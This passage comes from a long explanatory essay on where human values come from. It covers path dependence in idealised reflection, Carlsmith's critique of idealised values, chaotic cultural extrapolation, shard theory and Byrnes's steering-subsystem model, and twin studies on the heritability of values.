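| Average the starting view with every argument heard | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hear everything, then average the starting view with the arguments within 0.3 of it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging avoids the problem because the result depends only on which arguments she has heard. She moves halfway towards the first argument, a third of the way towards the second, and by a smaller fraction for each one after that. Averaging also reduces the influence of the starting view. Two people who start at 0.4 and 0.6 end at about 0.47 and 0.53 after two arguments, and the gap keeps shrinking as they hear more.

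Under the last rule, the order of the arguments also doesn't matter, but people's views don't converge. Someone who starts at 0.6 accepts only the argument for 0.8 and ends at 0.7, while someone who starts at 0.4 accepts only the argument for 0.2 and ends at 0.3. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.4. So if upbringing sets the starting view, proving that order doesn't matter isn't enough to show that reflection removes the effect of upbringing.

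In Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising the probability of a hypothesis, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result either. A doctor multiplies the odds that a patient has malaria by a number for each test result, allowing for any overlap between the tests, and the product is the same in any order. But this method applies to a hypothesis that is true or false whatever the doctor concludes. Most of the theories above don't assume that there is such a fact about how much autonomy should count. They define the right answer as the one that reflection would produce.

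These rules are independent of order because they keep the standard for judging arguments fixed. That seems too restrictive, since people often learn that their standards were poor. A juror who notices that she always believes the more emotional witness has good reason to judge later testimony differently. A rule of reflection that let the standard change could still be independent of order, but nobody has shown this for anything resembling human thought.

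### Can one person take everything in?

Full-information accounts might avoid the question of order if they could describe a person who already knew everything. But David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) argues that people can represent even an ordinary fact vividly in different ways, and that the choice affects what they want. A patient who watches a film of an operation and one who reads a clear account of its results may both understand what surgery involves, but only one of them may still want it. Telling people to represent the facts as vividly as possible doesn't settle which representation they should use.

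David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a further problem in the mid-1990s. To compare possible lives, an ideal adviser would have to know what living each one is like. But living in a closed religious community feels the way it does partly because the person has never known any other life. An adviser who remembers ten years as a touring musician cannot have that experience, and one who has never left the community cannot judge the musician's life. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He doubted that anyone in that condition could compare the lives reliably. Rosati asked why a person should accept the verdict of an adviser who has been so changed by these experiences that she no longer shares the person's outlook.

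Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) illustrates this worry with a thought experiment. He supposes that full information would require a brain the size of a galaxy, and imagines meeting a version of himself who has one. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. He can't explain why, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, although the machines probably aren't conscious. The ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, the ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the same process of becoming fully informed. Even so, it is unclear whether he should take the advice or regard galaxy Joe as an alien who started out as him.

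Railton's adviser would be somewhat easier to trust, because he has to say what he would want for the ordinary Joe and not for himself. Requiring less than full information also helps. To decide about the distant job, the woman needs to know how her father would manage without her and what the work would be like, but not what it is like to be a medieval monk. A normal person could take in most of the relevant facts, though somebody would have to decide which facts were relevant.

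### Choosing the idealisation

That decision illustrates Carlsmith's main objection, that choosing an ideal process is itself a value judgment. We can judge who is best at telling the time by comparing people's answers with the actual time, but if reflection is supposed to determine what is valuable, there is nothing to compare its results with.

He gives the example of an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or logical errors. The altruist now thinks that reading it would brainwash him, but if he reads it, he will think that it opened his eyes. "Full information" seems to include the novel, but he can't use that standard to decide which description is right.

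One might exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its content, since a speaker who could talk people into anything is not a good guide to value. But Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home town and family in much the same way, and would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. Strictly applied, this criterion would remove the woman's devotion to her father along with the effects of propaganda.

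Another approach is to let each person choose how to reflect. Arbital does something like this by using conditions the person would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that merely change their mind. But a person can have conflicting views about how to reflect. The woman might trust her own judgment after a quiet weekend alone, and also think that nobody should decide such things without consulting the elders. If we use the method she currently prefers, we assume that she can't be wrong about it. To use the one she would prefer after ideal reflection, we would first need to know what ideal reflection is. Her approval of the process afterward wouldn't be enough to justify it, since successful brainwashing would earn her approval too.

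This problem also affects Frankfurt's account. Suppose a woman wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would say the wish represents her better than the spite. But Carlsmith notes that both are desires, and that we still need a reason to give more authority to the wish, which is a desire about another desire.

People find it hard to tell which of their society's moral rules nearly everyone shares and which are local, because they learn both kinds in the same way and meet with the same disapproval for breaking them. One critic of coherent extrapolated volition argues that whoever runs the process must therefore decide what counts as coherent from within a particular culture. People elsewhere could see the result as a foreign standard.

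### Replies to these objections

A defender can hope that the choice of process won't matter much, because a person might reach roughly the same preferences through many different methods, starting from many different moods and reading lists. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. But it is an empirical claim about how people think, and the example with two arguments shows that considering every argument carefully doesn't guarantee it.

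A better reply is that some disagreement between the possible results is tolerable. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Similarly, Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing as much helium as possible. If nearly all of them reject a way of life, that life would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else. The woman's reflective selves might disagree about taking the distant job, but probably none of them would abandon her father without a word. On this view, the core is a set of limits, as in the modest versions considered earlier, and it would settle fewer of the decisions that people find difficult.

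A commenter on the essay suggested proceeding by small steps. A person who is exhausted or in danger can first imagine a rested and safe version of themselves, let that version choose the next improvement, and so on, with each step modest enough for the previous self to approve. This seems sensible, and Carlsmith agreed that it was reasonable to defer to such a process, but small steps don't remove path dependence. The woman who started at 0.5 never moved by more than 0.15 at a time and approved of every step, yet she could end up near 0.8 or near 0.2. The commenter acknowledged that even simple steps involve value judgments and can change the balance between someone's conflicting desires.

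Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers. They can learn from what a calmer or better-informed self would choose, but they must still decide how far to follow that choice, and in deciding they partly create their values. This view avoids most of the objections, but it gives up the idea that reflection uncovers existing preferences, which was the reason for looking to reflection for an intrinsic core.

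### Extrapolating a whole culture

To apply the condition that people "had grown up farther together", someone has to predict how those people would influence each other over years or generations, a problem that doesn't arise for one person thinking alone. Dearnaley, who also criticised the search for a natural upbringing, argues that this prediction is impossible beyond a short horizon because cultural change is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they dominate the outcome, which is why meteorologists cannot forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

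The usual measure of this growth is the Lyapunov time, the period in which a small error becomes about 2.7 times as large. If the initial error is ε₀ and the Lyapunov time is T, then after time t the error is roughly

ε(t) = ε₀ · e^(t/T).

Measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately would extend predictions by only about 2.3 Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time for a society's values were ten years, a figure invented for illustration, that would add 23 years. Dearnaley concludes that nobody can extrapolate more than a few Lyapunov times ahead. New technology makes prediction harder still, because anyone who could predict a future discovery in detail would already have made it.

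If he is right, the commenter's hope that cultural influences cancel out is badly mistaken for whole societies. Confluence requires different histories to converge, but in a chaotic system even nearly identical histories separate. There would also be no obvious date at which to end the reflection, since people's values after 200 more years together might differ from their values after 210.

Dearnaley's evidence is mainly an analogy with fashion, which moves in rough cycles but never repeats exactly. He doesn't estimate a Lyapunov time for values, and some values may change much more slowly and steadily than fashion does. He also notes that climate is easier to predict than weather. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July can be confident that the month will be warmer than January. Someone might likewise be able to predict the range within which a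 society's values would stay, without predicting how they would change within it. The objection has little force against more modest forms of reflection, such as a person reading about her father's illness this evening, because they don't require a forecast of the next two centuries.

### What happens when people reflect

Experiments can't produce ideal reflection, but they can show whether ordinary reflection tends to make people's preferences more alike. Across two studies in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 30 people at the University of Waterloo discuss their values with a language model, the kind of AI system that powers chatbots. In one study, 21 participants watched a computer-controlled character pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards with different owners, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. In the other,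 nine decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk when it couldn't avoid harming someone.

The participants first explained their reactions to a few examples. The language model then guessed what their judgments depended on and suggested other features to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the system, gives the example of a participant who seems to care whether the character stays in its own orchard. The system might ask whether it also matters if the character steals apples or helps to pick up rubbish. After this conversation, every participant judged the same 50 scenarios.

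Predictions of these judgments based on the conversations were 9–12% more accurate than those from a similar method without the reflective dialogue. But the participants still differed widely over what counted as respectful or right. Reflection seems to have made each person's standard easier to identify without producing a common one.

The study can't show whether the participants moved closer together, because they judged the 50 scenarios only after the conversation. It also can't show whether the conversation uncovered standards they already had or created new ones. Blair and colleagues themselves assume that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations. A participant who had never thought about rubbish in an orchard may have started to care about it because the language model brought it up. To test for path dependence, researchers would need to collect judgments before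 and after the conversation and give everyone the same suggestions, in an order randomized for each person.

Studies of group discussion do compare views before and after. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Views within each group moved closer together, but the Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities ended further apart. This resembles the case of the woman who hears the argument for 0.8 first in one life and the argument for 0.2 first in another, although the discussions were short and people heard mainly from those who already agreed with them.

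Deliberative polls are designed to correct for this. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, provide balanced briefing materials, and mix people with different views in moderated groups. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean analysed several of these polls in 2013 and found that deliberation tended to make people's rankings more "single-peaked". Rankings are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along one scale, such as from low to high public spending, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Someone who wants low spending but would choose high spending over moderate doesn't fit this pattern. After deliberation, more participants agreed on the scale, even where they still disagreed about which point on it was best.

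## What can genes specify about what people want?

People start any reflection with wants they already have, and some of those wants depend on their genes. Genes carry instructions for building proteins, and other stretches of DNA affect when and where cells build them. Any genetic influence on a preference therefore has to work through the body, by changing how sense organs, nerve cells and glands develop, rather than by specifying the want directly. This explains a liking for sweet food more easily than a wish not to die, because the liking starts with a molecule on the tongue, while no sense organ detects death.

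### From a gene to a want

A taste for sugar begins with a receptor, a structure on cells of the tongue that reacts to sugar molecules. Cats have a broken copy of one of the genes for this receptor and show no interest in sugar. People inherit different versions of a bitter-taste receptor gene, so Brussels sprouts may taste unpleasantly bitter to one person and quite mild to another. This difference can last a lifetime, although neither person has a gene specifically for liking or disliking sprouts.

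Liking sugar takes more than detecting it. Nerves carry the signal from the tongue to the brainstem, at the base of the brain, where circuits that already work at birth respond to it. Newborns relax their faces and suck when given sugar water. The taste also triggers a reward signal, which makes the brain more likely to repeat whatever it just did.

Innate signals of this kind extend beyond food. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness. It also cites patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus, a small region above the brainstem. These cases suggest that genes can supply the feeling of shame, but not that they determine what a person is ashamed of.

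A child then has to learn where sugar comes from, and some associations are easier to learn than others. Rats that feel sick after drinking flavoured water will avoid the flavour, but they rarely learn to avoid a light or noise that came with the drink. Someone who falls ill after eating a cream cake may avoid cream cakes for years, even if they know a virus was to blame. Inherited biases can also affect attention. A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writes that psychologists once believed people inherit a fear of snakes and spiders, but that more recent work suggests people inherit a tendency to notice those shapes, which makes them more likely to learn the fear.

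Genes can also change a want at a particular age. Children prefer stronger sweetness than adults do, and the difference fades during adolescence. Sexual desire changes much more at puberty. A contributor to the discussion of *The heritability of human values* says that in such cases development, rather than learning, changes the innate reward signals.

The wish not to die is much harder to trace this way. People have receptors for damaged tissue and for the carbon dioxide that builds up when they can't breathe, and both produce very unpleasant signals. Babies startle at sudden loud noises. Inherited biases make some dangers easier to learn about, and puberty may change how much risk someone will accept for excitement. Together these keep people away from many things that could kill them, but none of them responds to death itself. A man who dreads dying painlessly in his sleep fears something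 he has never sensed and had to learn about from dead pets, funerals and what adults told him.

### The capacity argument

One reason to doubt that genes specify adult wants in detail is that the genome is far too small to describe an adult brain. Each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs can take one of four forms, which is two bits of information. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Naming the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes about 36 bits, since 2³⁶ is close to 86 billion. The totals are

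genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes;

wiring: 10¹⁴ × 36 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of connections would therefore need about 600,000 times as much space as the whole genome provides. Other assumptions give somewhat different figures. *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023) uses an average of 7,000 synapses per neuron, or about 600 trillion in total, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the ratio at a million or more. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain.

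This rules out a synapse-by-synapse plan for a human brain, but not for every animal's brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and several thousand synapses, so a list of its connections would fit into its genome thousands of times over.

Describing something can take far more information than generating it. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this with Julia sets, intricate mathematical figures that a very short formula can produce but that would take endless information to describe point by point. The length of the shortest program that generates a thing is its Kolmogorov complexity. No genome could list the positions of the body's trillions of cells, yet nearly everyone grows two kidneys and five fingers on each hand, because cells follow local rules, such as dividing until a chemical signal from their neighbours becomes too weak. Similar rules could produce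 a brain in which certain circuits form reliably even though no gene lists their synapses.

The genome also has plenty of room for such rules. Even 1% of it could hold about 7.5 megabytes, enough for more than a million words of English text. The genome's limited capacity therefore doesn't imply that people have only a few simple innate wants.

Chance also limits what genes can specify. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out that random variation in development and gene activity produces differences that nobody could predict from the genome alone. Broad features of the brain can be the same in almost everyone even if the fine wiring differs between identical twins. A preference that depended on the exact wiring of a few thousand neurons would therefore be unlikely to be innate.

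### Shard theory and learned concepts

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people could get from crude innate rewards to adult values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the AI research centre where Turner was working, describes a value as an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that certain contexts activate. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. When a joke makes a friend smile, for example, the smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend. After enough meetings like this, the person values the friendship.

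Sweet food fits this theory well. A baby who tastes juice from a pouch gets a reward, and so becomes more likely to grab the pouch, then to crawl to it, and later to work out where her parents keep it. The same reward signal could lead one child to want honey and another to want lollipops, if each had tasted sugar only in that form.

The theory's most disputed claim is that innate circuits can't detect abstract concepts. Turner argues that the concept of death is learned, and that nobody could predict before birth which neurons will come to represent it, so genes can't make people afraid of death by wiring those neurons directly to a fear response. He reached this conclusion by thinking about artificial neural networks. Programmers who wanted an AI to value trees couldn't write code before its training that would later find its concept of a tree. Similarly, he thinks no innate circuit detects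 that a person is thinking about their family, is cheating on a partner, or is talking to someone of higher status. He accepts that an innate circuit could detect a cute face, because the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places.

An innate circuit that looks for the concept of a person at one fixed location in the brain is an unlikely explanation of why people care about each other. It would need the concept to form in nearly the same place in every brain, but Turner points out that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, and blind people care about others too. He acknowledges that this doesn't exclude other kinds of detector. He first put the chance that evolution had found some such workaround at less than 4%. After talking to another researcher, he put the chance that innate circuits detect several interesting mental events at 8%,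 and later lowered it to 3%.

One commenter proposed "proxy matching", in which a simple innate detector recognises something early in life and a more detailed learned concept gradually replaces it. Imprinting works roughly this way. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large moving thing nearby, and its brain learns what that thing looks like. It's usually the mother, but chicks have also imprinted on humans and gliders. Turner replied that this doesn't solve the problem he described, because the innate circuit responds only to what the chick can see. He couldn't think of a proxy that would detect something like being cheated reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing it.

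Another commenter objected that animals were regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a large cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex receives signals about the state of the body and learns its concepts partly by predicting those signals. Thinking about a dangerous-looking armed man can therefore trigger the body's old alarm response without any circuit that detects the concept "armed man". Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

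Turner and his critics disagree partly about what it means for genes to specify something. Turner accepts that genes influence values indirectly, and his critics accept that the details are learned. The remaining question is how rich and reliable that influence is. Geoffrey Miller, who wrote the critique from behaviour genetics, thinks the heritability of values shows that the influence is stronger than shard theory allows.

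Fear of death may not need a special mechanism. The commenter who described proxy matching suggests that brains learn partly by seeking control over what happens to them, and death removes all control. People with plans of any kind also have a reason to stay alive to carry them out. Nearly everyone could then come to avoid death in almost any upbringing, so the wish to live would belong to a shared core without being innate. This explains less well why the man dreads a peaceful death at ninety, since he may have few plans left.

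*Shard Theory*, a critique from psychology and neuroscience, argues that the theory neglects top-down influences on what people learn to value. A woman who reads that her favourite sweets contain a poison may stop wanting them before she has had a bad experience with them. Her new knowledge changes the preference without a new reward, although shard theorists could reply that earlier experiences taught her to care about poison.

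### Byrnes's teacher inside the brain

In a closely related theory, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes in more detail how innate signals become attached to learned concepts. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up most of the brain's volume, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with almost no useful knowledge, and the mostly innate steering subsystem sends it rewards and other training signals. In his *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function.

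The steering subsystem can't contain the concept of a colleague, so it is unclear how someone could feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains Byrnes's proposal that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as cause goosebumps or tears. An assessor starts with inputs from many neurons and keeps those that improve its predictions. It can then respond to a thought before anything has happened to the body.

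Suppose a baby tastes cake and the steering subsystem responds with saliva and a reward. An assessor learns to predict this response from the sight of cake, and later from the word "cake" or a plan to visit the bakery. Just thinking of the plan can then make it attractive. Fear of death could develop similarly. After some painful falls and a near miss in traffic, an assessor learns to predict the body's alarm from more and more abstract signs of danger, until the thought of dying is enough to trigger it. Children with different experiences would learn different signs. A child who grows up with talk of a happy afterlife might learn a weaker association between death and alarm than one who doesn't.

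Byrnes applies the idea to social feelings in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he calls a sketch. Asterisk's essay is sympathetic but says that the biological details are incomplete and that testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

Some evidence fits the theory. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types, while the cortex and other learning regions mostly repeat the same types. In a preprint posted in February 2026, before peer review, Chen and Macosko interpret this variety as a complex innate reward function. But they adopted the division into learning and steering to explain the atlases, so the atlases are not an independent test of it. The same deep regions also control breathing, temperature and swallowing, which alone involves dozens of muscles,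 so we can't tell from the number of cell types how many of them affect what an animal wants.

### Why "learned" and "evolved" are not opposites

Evolutionary psychologists accept that people learn most of what they want, but deny that this makes genes less important. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that natural selection favours genes for their effects in an environment whose main features recur every generation. Genes then don't have to specify what the environment reliably provides. For example, a chick doesn't need an innate picture of a hen if a hen is always the first large thing it sees.

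People's lack of sexual interest in their siblings may be another example. Children who live together from an early age usually feel little attraction to each other as adults, whether or not they are related. For most of human history, such children were usually siblings, so a rule based on familiarity would have worked nearly as well as a test of kinship. Siblings who grow up apart lack this cue and may not develop the aversion.

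The same reasoning weakens one of Turner's arguments. He lowered his estimate to 3% partly because of Daniel Lehrman's criticism of Konrad Lorenz, who had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate. Lehrman cited research by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This is a good reason to ask how a behavior develops instead of just calling it innate. But every chick develops in an egg, so genes could reliably produce pecking through those movements.

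Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, write that most evolved psychological mechanisms are learning mechanisms. They determine what kinds of information a person responds to and how, and perhaps set some goals, but they don't fix the resulting beliefs and behaviour. For example, every healthy child can learn a language, but whether she speaks Swahili or Mandarin depends on the people around her.

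This view also explains how groups can come to differ without any genetic difference between them. One form of this is what Tooby and Cosmides called evoked culture, similarities that arise because people with the same evolved minds respond to the same conditions. Nettle and Heintz give the example of a community in which food becomes scarce. Without copying one another, many people might become more careful with resources, take an interest in preserving food, and start to disapprove of lavish feasts. The conditional core suggested earlier, in which danger during childhood makes people give more weight to social cohesion, would be evoked culture.

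Tooby and Cosmides compared evoked culture to a jukebox that already holds every tune and plays the one that local conditions select. They meant this as an extreme thought experiment, and Nettle and Heintz explain why it can't be the whole story. Experience changes the mechanisms themselves. Learning to read, for example, adapts brain circuits that evolved for recognising objects. People also influence one another, so what someone wants depends partly on whom they happened to meet and when. And each generation grows up with the institutions and tools that earlier generations left. The man who wanted to be a priest could choose only from the positions his society had created. Scarcity or danger may evoke a wish for security, but people can seek it in the priesthood only if their society has a church.

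### Agents that internalise a caregiver's rewards

Children also keep many of their parents' standards after the praise stops. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a computer model of how this might happen. In the model, a learning program called an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. The agent loses 0.045 points each time it moves forward. For the first 6,000 rounds, a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square. After the caregiver leaves, an ordinary agent soon stops reaching the square, because it still loses points by moving and no longer earns any by getting there.

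Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave other agents a second network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, these predictions took the place of the real rewards. With the symbols slightly changed, the agent's total reward is

U = E + P · S + (1 − P) · I.

E is the reward or penalty from the environment, S is the caregiver's reward, and I is the reward that the agent's own network generates. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards.

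These agents kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed. They could also improve without supervision. Some learned with one obstacle and then practised alone on grids with five. They did better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's rewards.

In another version, a second player could reach its goal only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when the player got there. After the caregiver left, agents with the extra network kept helping, even on new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they do something kind.

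The method failed when the network had learned too little. With a twelfth of the usual training data, agents earned more and more internal reward, in some cases by moving in loops, but reached the green square less often. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that a caregiver who praised the agent for moving the boulder could teach it to value moving boulders. Similarly, a child might come to care about tidying for its own sake when her parents only wanted a safe floor.

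The model shows that a simple mechanism can make borrowed goals last, but not that children use it. Its feedback is a single number, and its agents' only other goal is to save effort. Children have strong wants of their own and often reject what their parents praise.

Still, it separates what is built in from what is learned more clearly than any study of people could. The designers made the agent respond to social reward and gave it a network for predicting that reward, but they didn't build in any interest in green squares. If the caregiver had rewarded reaching a different square, the agent would presumably have gone there instead. Its goal would therefore fail the varied-upbringing test, even though by the end the agent pursues it without any outside reward.

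### What an innate core would contain

An innate core would probably contain few fully formed preferences. The liking for sweetness comes closest, since newborns show it, but it is a response to a taste rather than a ranking of foods. Most of the core would consist of reward signals, such as those for warmth, pain, company and approval, and rules for what people notice and how they learn from it. Many of these could be the same in everyone, but others would differ between people, as bitter-taste receptors do, and so belong to a personal core.

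Reward signals help form preferences but are not preferences themselves. The woman who stayed with her father might have the same innate response to approval in both of her lives. That response would help explain each choice without predisposing her to either.

Learning rules resemble a ranking even less, but they could explain why one person absorbs her household's outlook while another would turn out much the same in different homes. They help give each genotype its own reaction norm, the pattern of traits it produces across environments.

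## What do twin studies show about the origin of values?

If people inherit different reward signals and learning rules, those who share more genes should tend to want more similar things. Parents and children often have similar values, but parents provide both genes and a home, so the similarity could come from either or both. Studying twins helps researchers separate the two. Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same DNA, while fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people, as other siblings do. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so researchers attribute any extra similarity between identical twins to genes.

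Researchers use this comparison to estimate heritability, the share of the variance in a trait within a given population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. Variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A heritability of 0.36 for conformity among German children would mean that 36% of the variance in their scores is associated with differences in their genes. Because this figure describes differences across the group, it can't be used to divide any one child's conformity into a part from her genes and a part from her upbringing.

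### From two correlations to three shares

The standard method divides the variance into three parts. The genetic part is the heritability, h². The shared environment, c², covers influences that make siblings raised together more alike beyond their genes, such as family rules or a neighbourhood. The non-shared environment, e², covers influences that make them differ, such as separate friends or an illness that only one had. Measurement error also falls into e², because it makes twins look less alike, as when one of them ticks the wrong box.

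Identical twins share all the genetic influences and all the shared environment, so the correlation between them, rMZ, should equal h² + c². Fraternal twins share only half of the genetic part, so their correlation, rDZ, should equal ½h² + c². (MZ and DZ stand for monozygotic and dizygotic, the technical names for the two kinds of twins.) Solving these two equations gives

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

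e² = 1 − rMZ.

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, measured the values of German twins aged 7 to 11. For conformity, which includes being polite and not upsetting others, the correlation was 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins of the same sex. The formulas then give

h² = 2 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 0.36

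c² = 2 × 0.22 − 0.40 = 0.04

e² = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 138 identical and 132 same-sex fraternal pairs, and the formula for h² doubles any error in the difference between the two correlations. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for the heritability of conformity runs from about zero to almost 0.8.

For achievement, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.04, so the same formulas give an h² of 0.90 and a c² of −0.41. But c² is a share of the variance and can't be negative, so either chance distorted the correlations or one of the method's assumptions was wrong.

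### What the formulas assume

The most disputed assumption is that identical twins don't experience more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Time's *Spend Too Much For Those Shoes?*, an article about a twin study of shoppers, objects that society expects identical twins to think and behave identically, and that people generally live up to those expectations. If this raised the correlation between identical twins by 0.05, the estimate of h² would rise by 0.10. But parents of identical twins may try hard to treat them as individuals, which would lower the estimate.

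Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, tested one part of this assumption in a sample of Australian adults. Identical twins had lived together for 22.4 years on average and fraternal twins for 20.4, but pairs who had lived together longer were not reliably more alike in their attitudes to risk or delay. This suggests that the difference in time spent together didn't distort the comparison, though it doesn't show whether other people treated the two kinds of twins differently.

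The formulas also assume that parents don't resemble each other in the trait. If conformists tend to marry conformists, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variants, and the method wrongly counts some of the resulting likeness as shared environment. In the German study, mothers' and fathers' conformity correlated at 0.17. Allowing for this correlation in Kandler and colleagues' equations raises the heritability estimate from 0.36 to about 0.43.

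Finally, the method assumes that the effects of different genes add up. Some effects may instead depend on a particular combination of genes, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins often don't. The correlation between fraternal twins can then be less than half the correlation between identical twins, as it was for achievement, which makes the estimate of c² negative.

### Values in German twins and their parents

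To find out why children's values resemble their parents', Kandler and colleagues studied 399 pairs of twins, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. Each person rated how similar they were to the people in 30 short descriptions, such as somebody who likes to take risks and is always looking for adventures. The descriptions covered eight of the ten values in Schwartz's list. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that the scores would reflect priorities and not a general tendency to agree.

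Studies that also include the twins' parents can estimate how much the home makes children resemble their parents. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so researchers can use the estimated genetic effects to predict how similar parents and children should be. They attribute any additional similarity to the home. For conformity, the genetic effects in the final model imply a parent–child correlation of about 0.16. The observed correlations were only 0.05 to 0.13, so there was no additional similarity for parental teaching to explain.

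The table gives the shares of variance for all eight values. "Other shared environment" means influences that made twins alike but did not come from their parents' values, such as common friends.

| Value | Genes | Parents' influence | Other shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 47% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Benevolence | 40% | 1% | 0% | 57% |
| Self-direction | 39% | 1% | 0% | 56% |
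| Conformity | 27% | 0% | 11% | 62% |
| Stimulation | 23% | 0% | 9% | 68% |
| Power | 21% | 3% | 13% | 58% |
| Hedonism | 12% | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Security | 0% | 4% | 11% | 85% |
| Average | 26% | 1% | 7% | 65% |

(In a few rows the shares fall short of 100% because parents' genes also go with the kind of home they provide, and the researchers counted this overlap separately.)

Parents and children therefore resembled each other mainly for genetic reasons, but most of the variance in values came from environmental influences that family members did not share. Some of this non-shared variance was measurement error. After correcting for it, Kandler and colleagues attributed an average of 37% of the variance to genes and 50% to the non-shared environment.

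A zero in the table means that an effect was too small to detect in this sample. The researchers dropped effects that were not statistically significant from their final models, and the estimates depended on the choice of model. For security, genes accounted for 16% of the variance instead of none when the model left out the other shared environment.

The figures for parents also miss some of their influence. A strict father may make one twin obedient and the other rebellious, and twin studies would count his effect as non-shared environment because it makes the twins differ. Adoption studies test parental influence more directly, since adoptive parents and children share no genes, and they have found effects of the home on several social attitudes. *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* (Petrova, 2026) reports on new research in which household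 upbringing strongly influenced the desire for social conformity, while a preference for some groups to dominate others depended more on experiences outside the home. It is therefore too early to conclude from the German children that parents can't teach conformity.

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review by Twito and Knafo-Noam, covers all the twin studies of values published up to then. In most of them, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Small studies can usually detect only large effects, so leaving out the non-significant estimates probably makes heritability look higher than it typically is.

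### Risk, patience and compromise

Economists usually infer preferences from choices instead of asking people what matters to them. Kettlewell and colleagues asked 560 pairs of twins to choose between a sure payment and a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. Other tasks offered lotteries with unknown odds, or a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The researchers picked one task at random and paid participants according to their choices in it, about 15 Australian dollars on average.

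People make mistakes in experimental tasks that measure risk preference, and an ordinary twin analysis counts those mistakes as non-shared environment. Earlier research had suggested that about 40% of the variation in these measures is noise. If so, a heritability of 0.42 in the underlying preference would show up as only about 0.25. Kettlewell and colleagues therefore estimated preferences, mistakes and heritability together.

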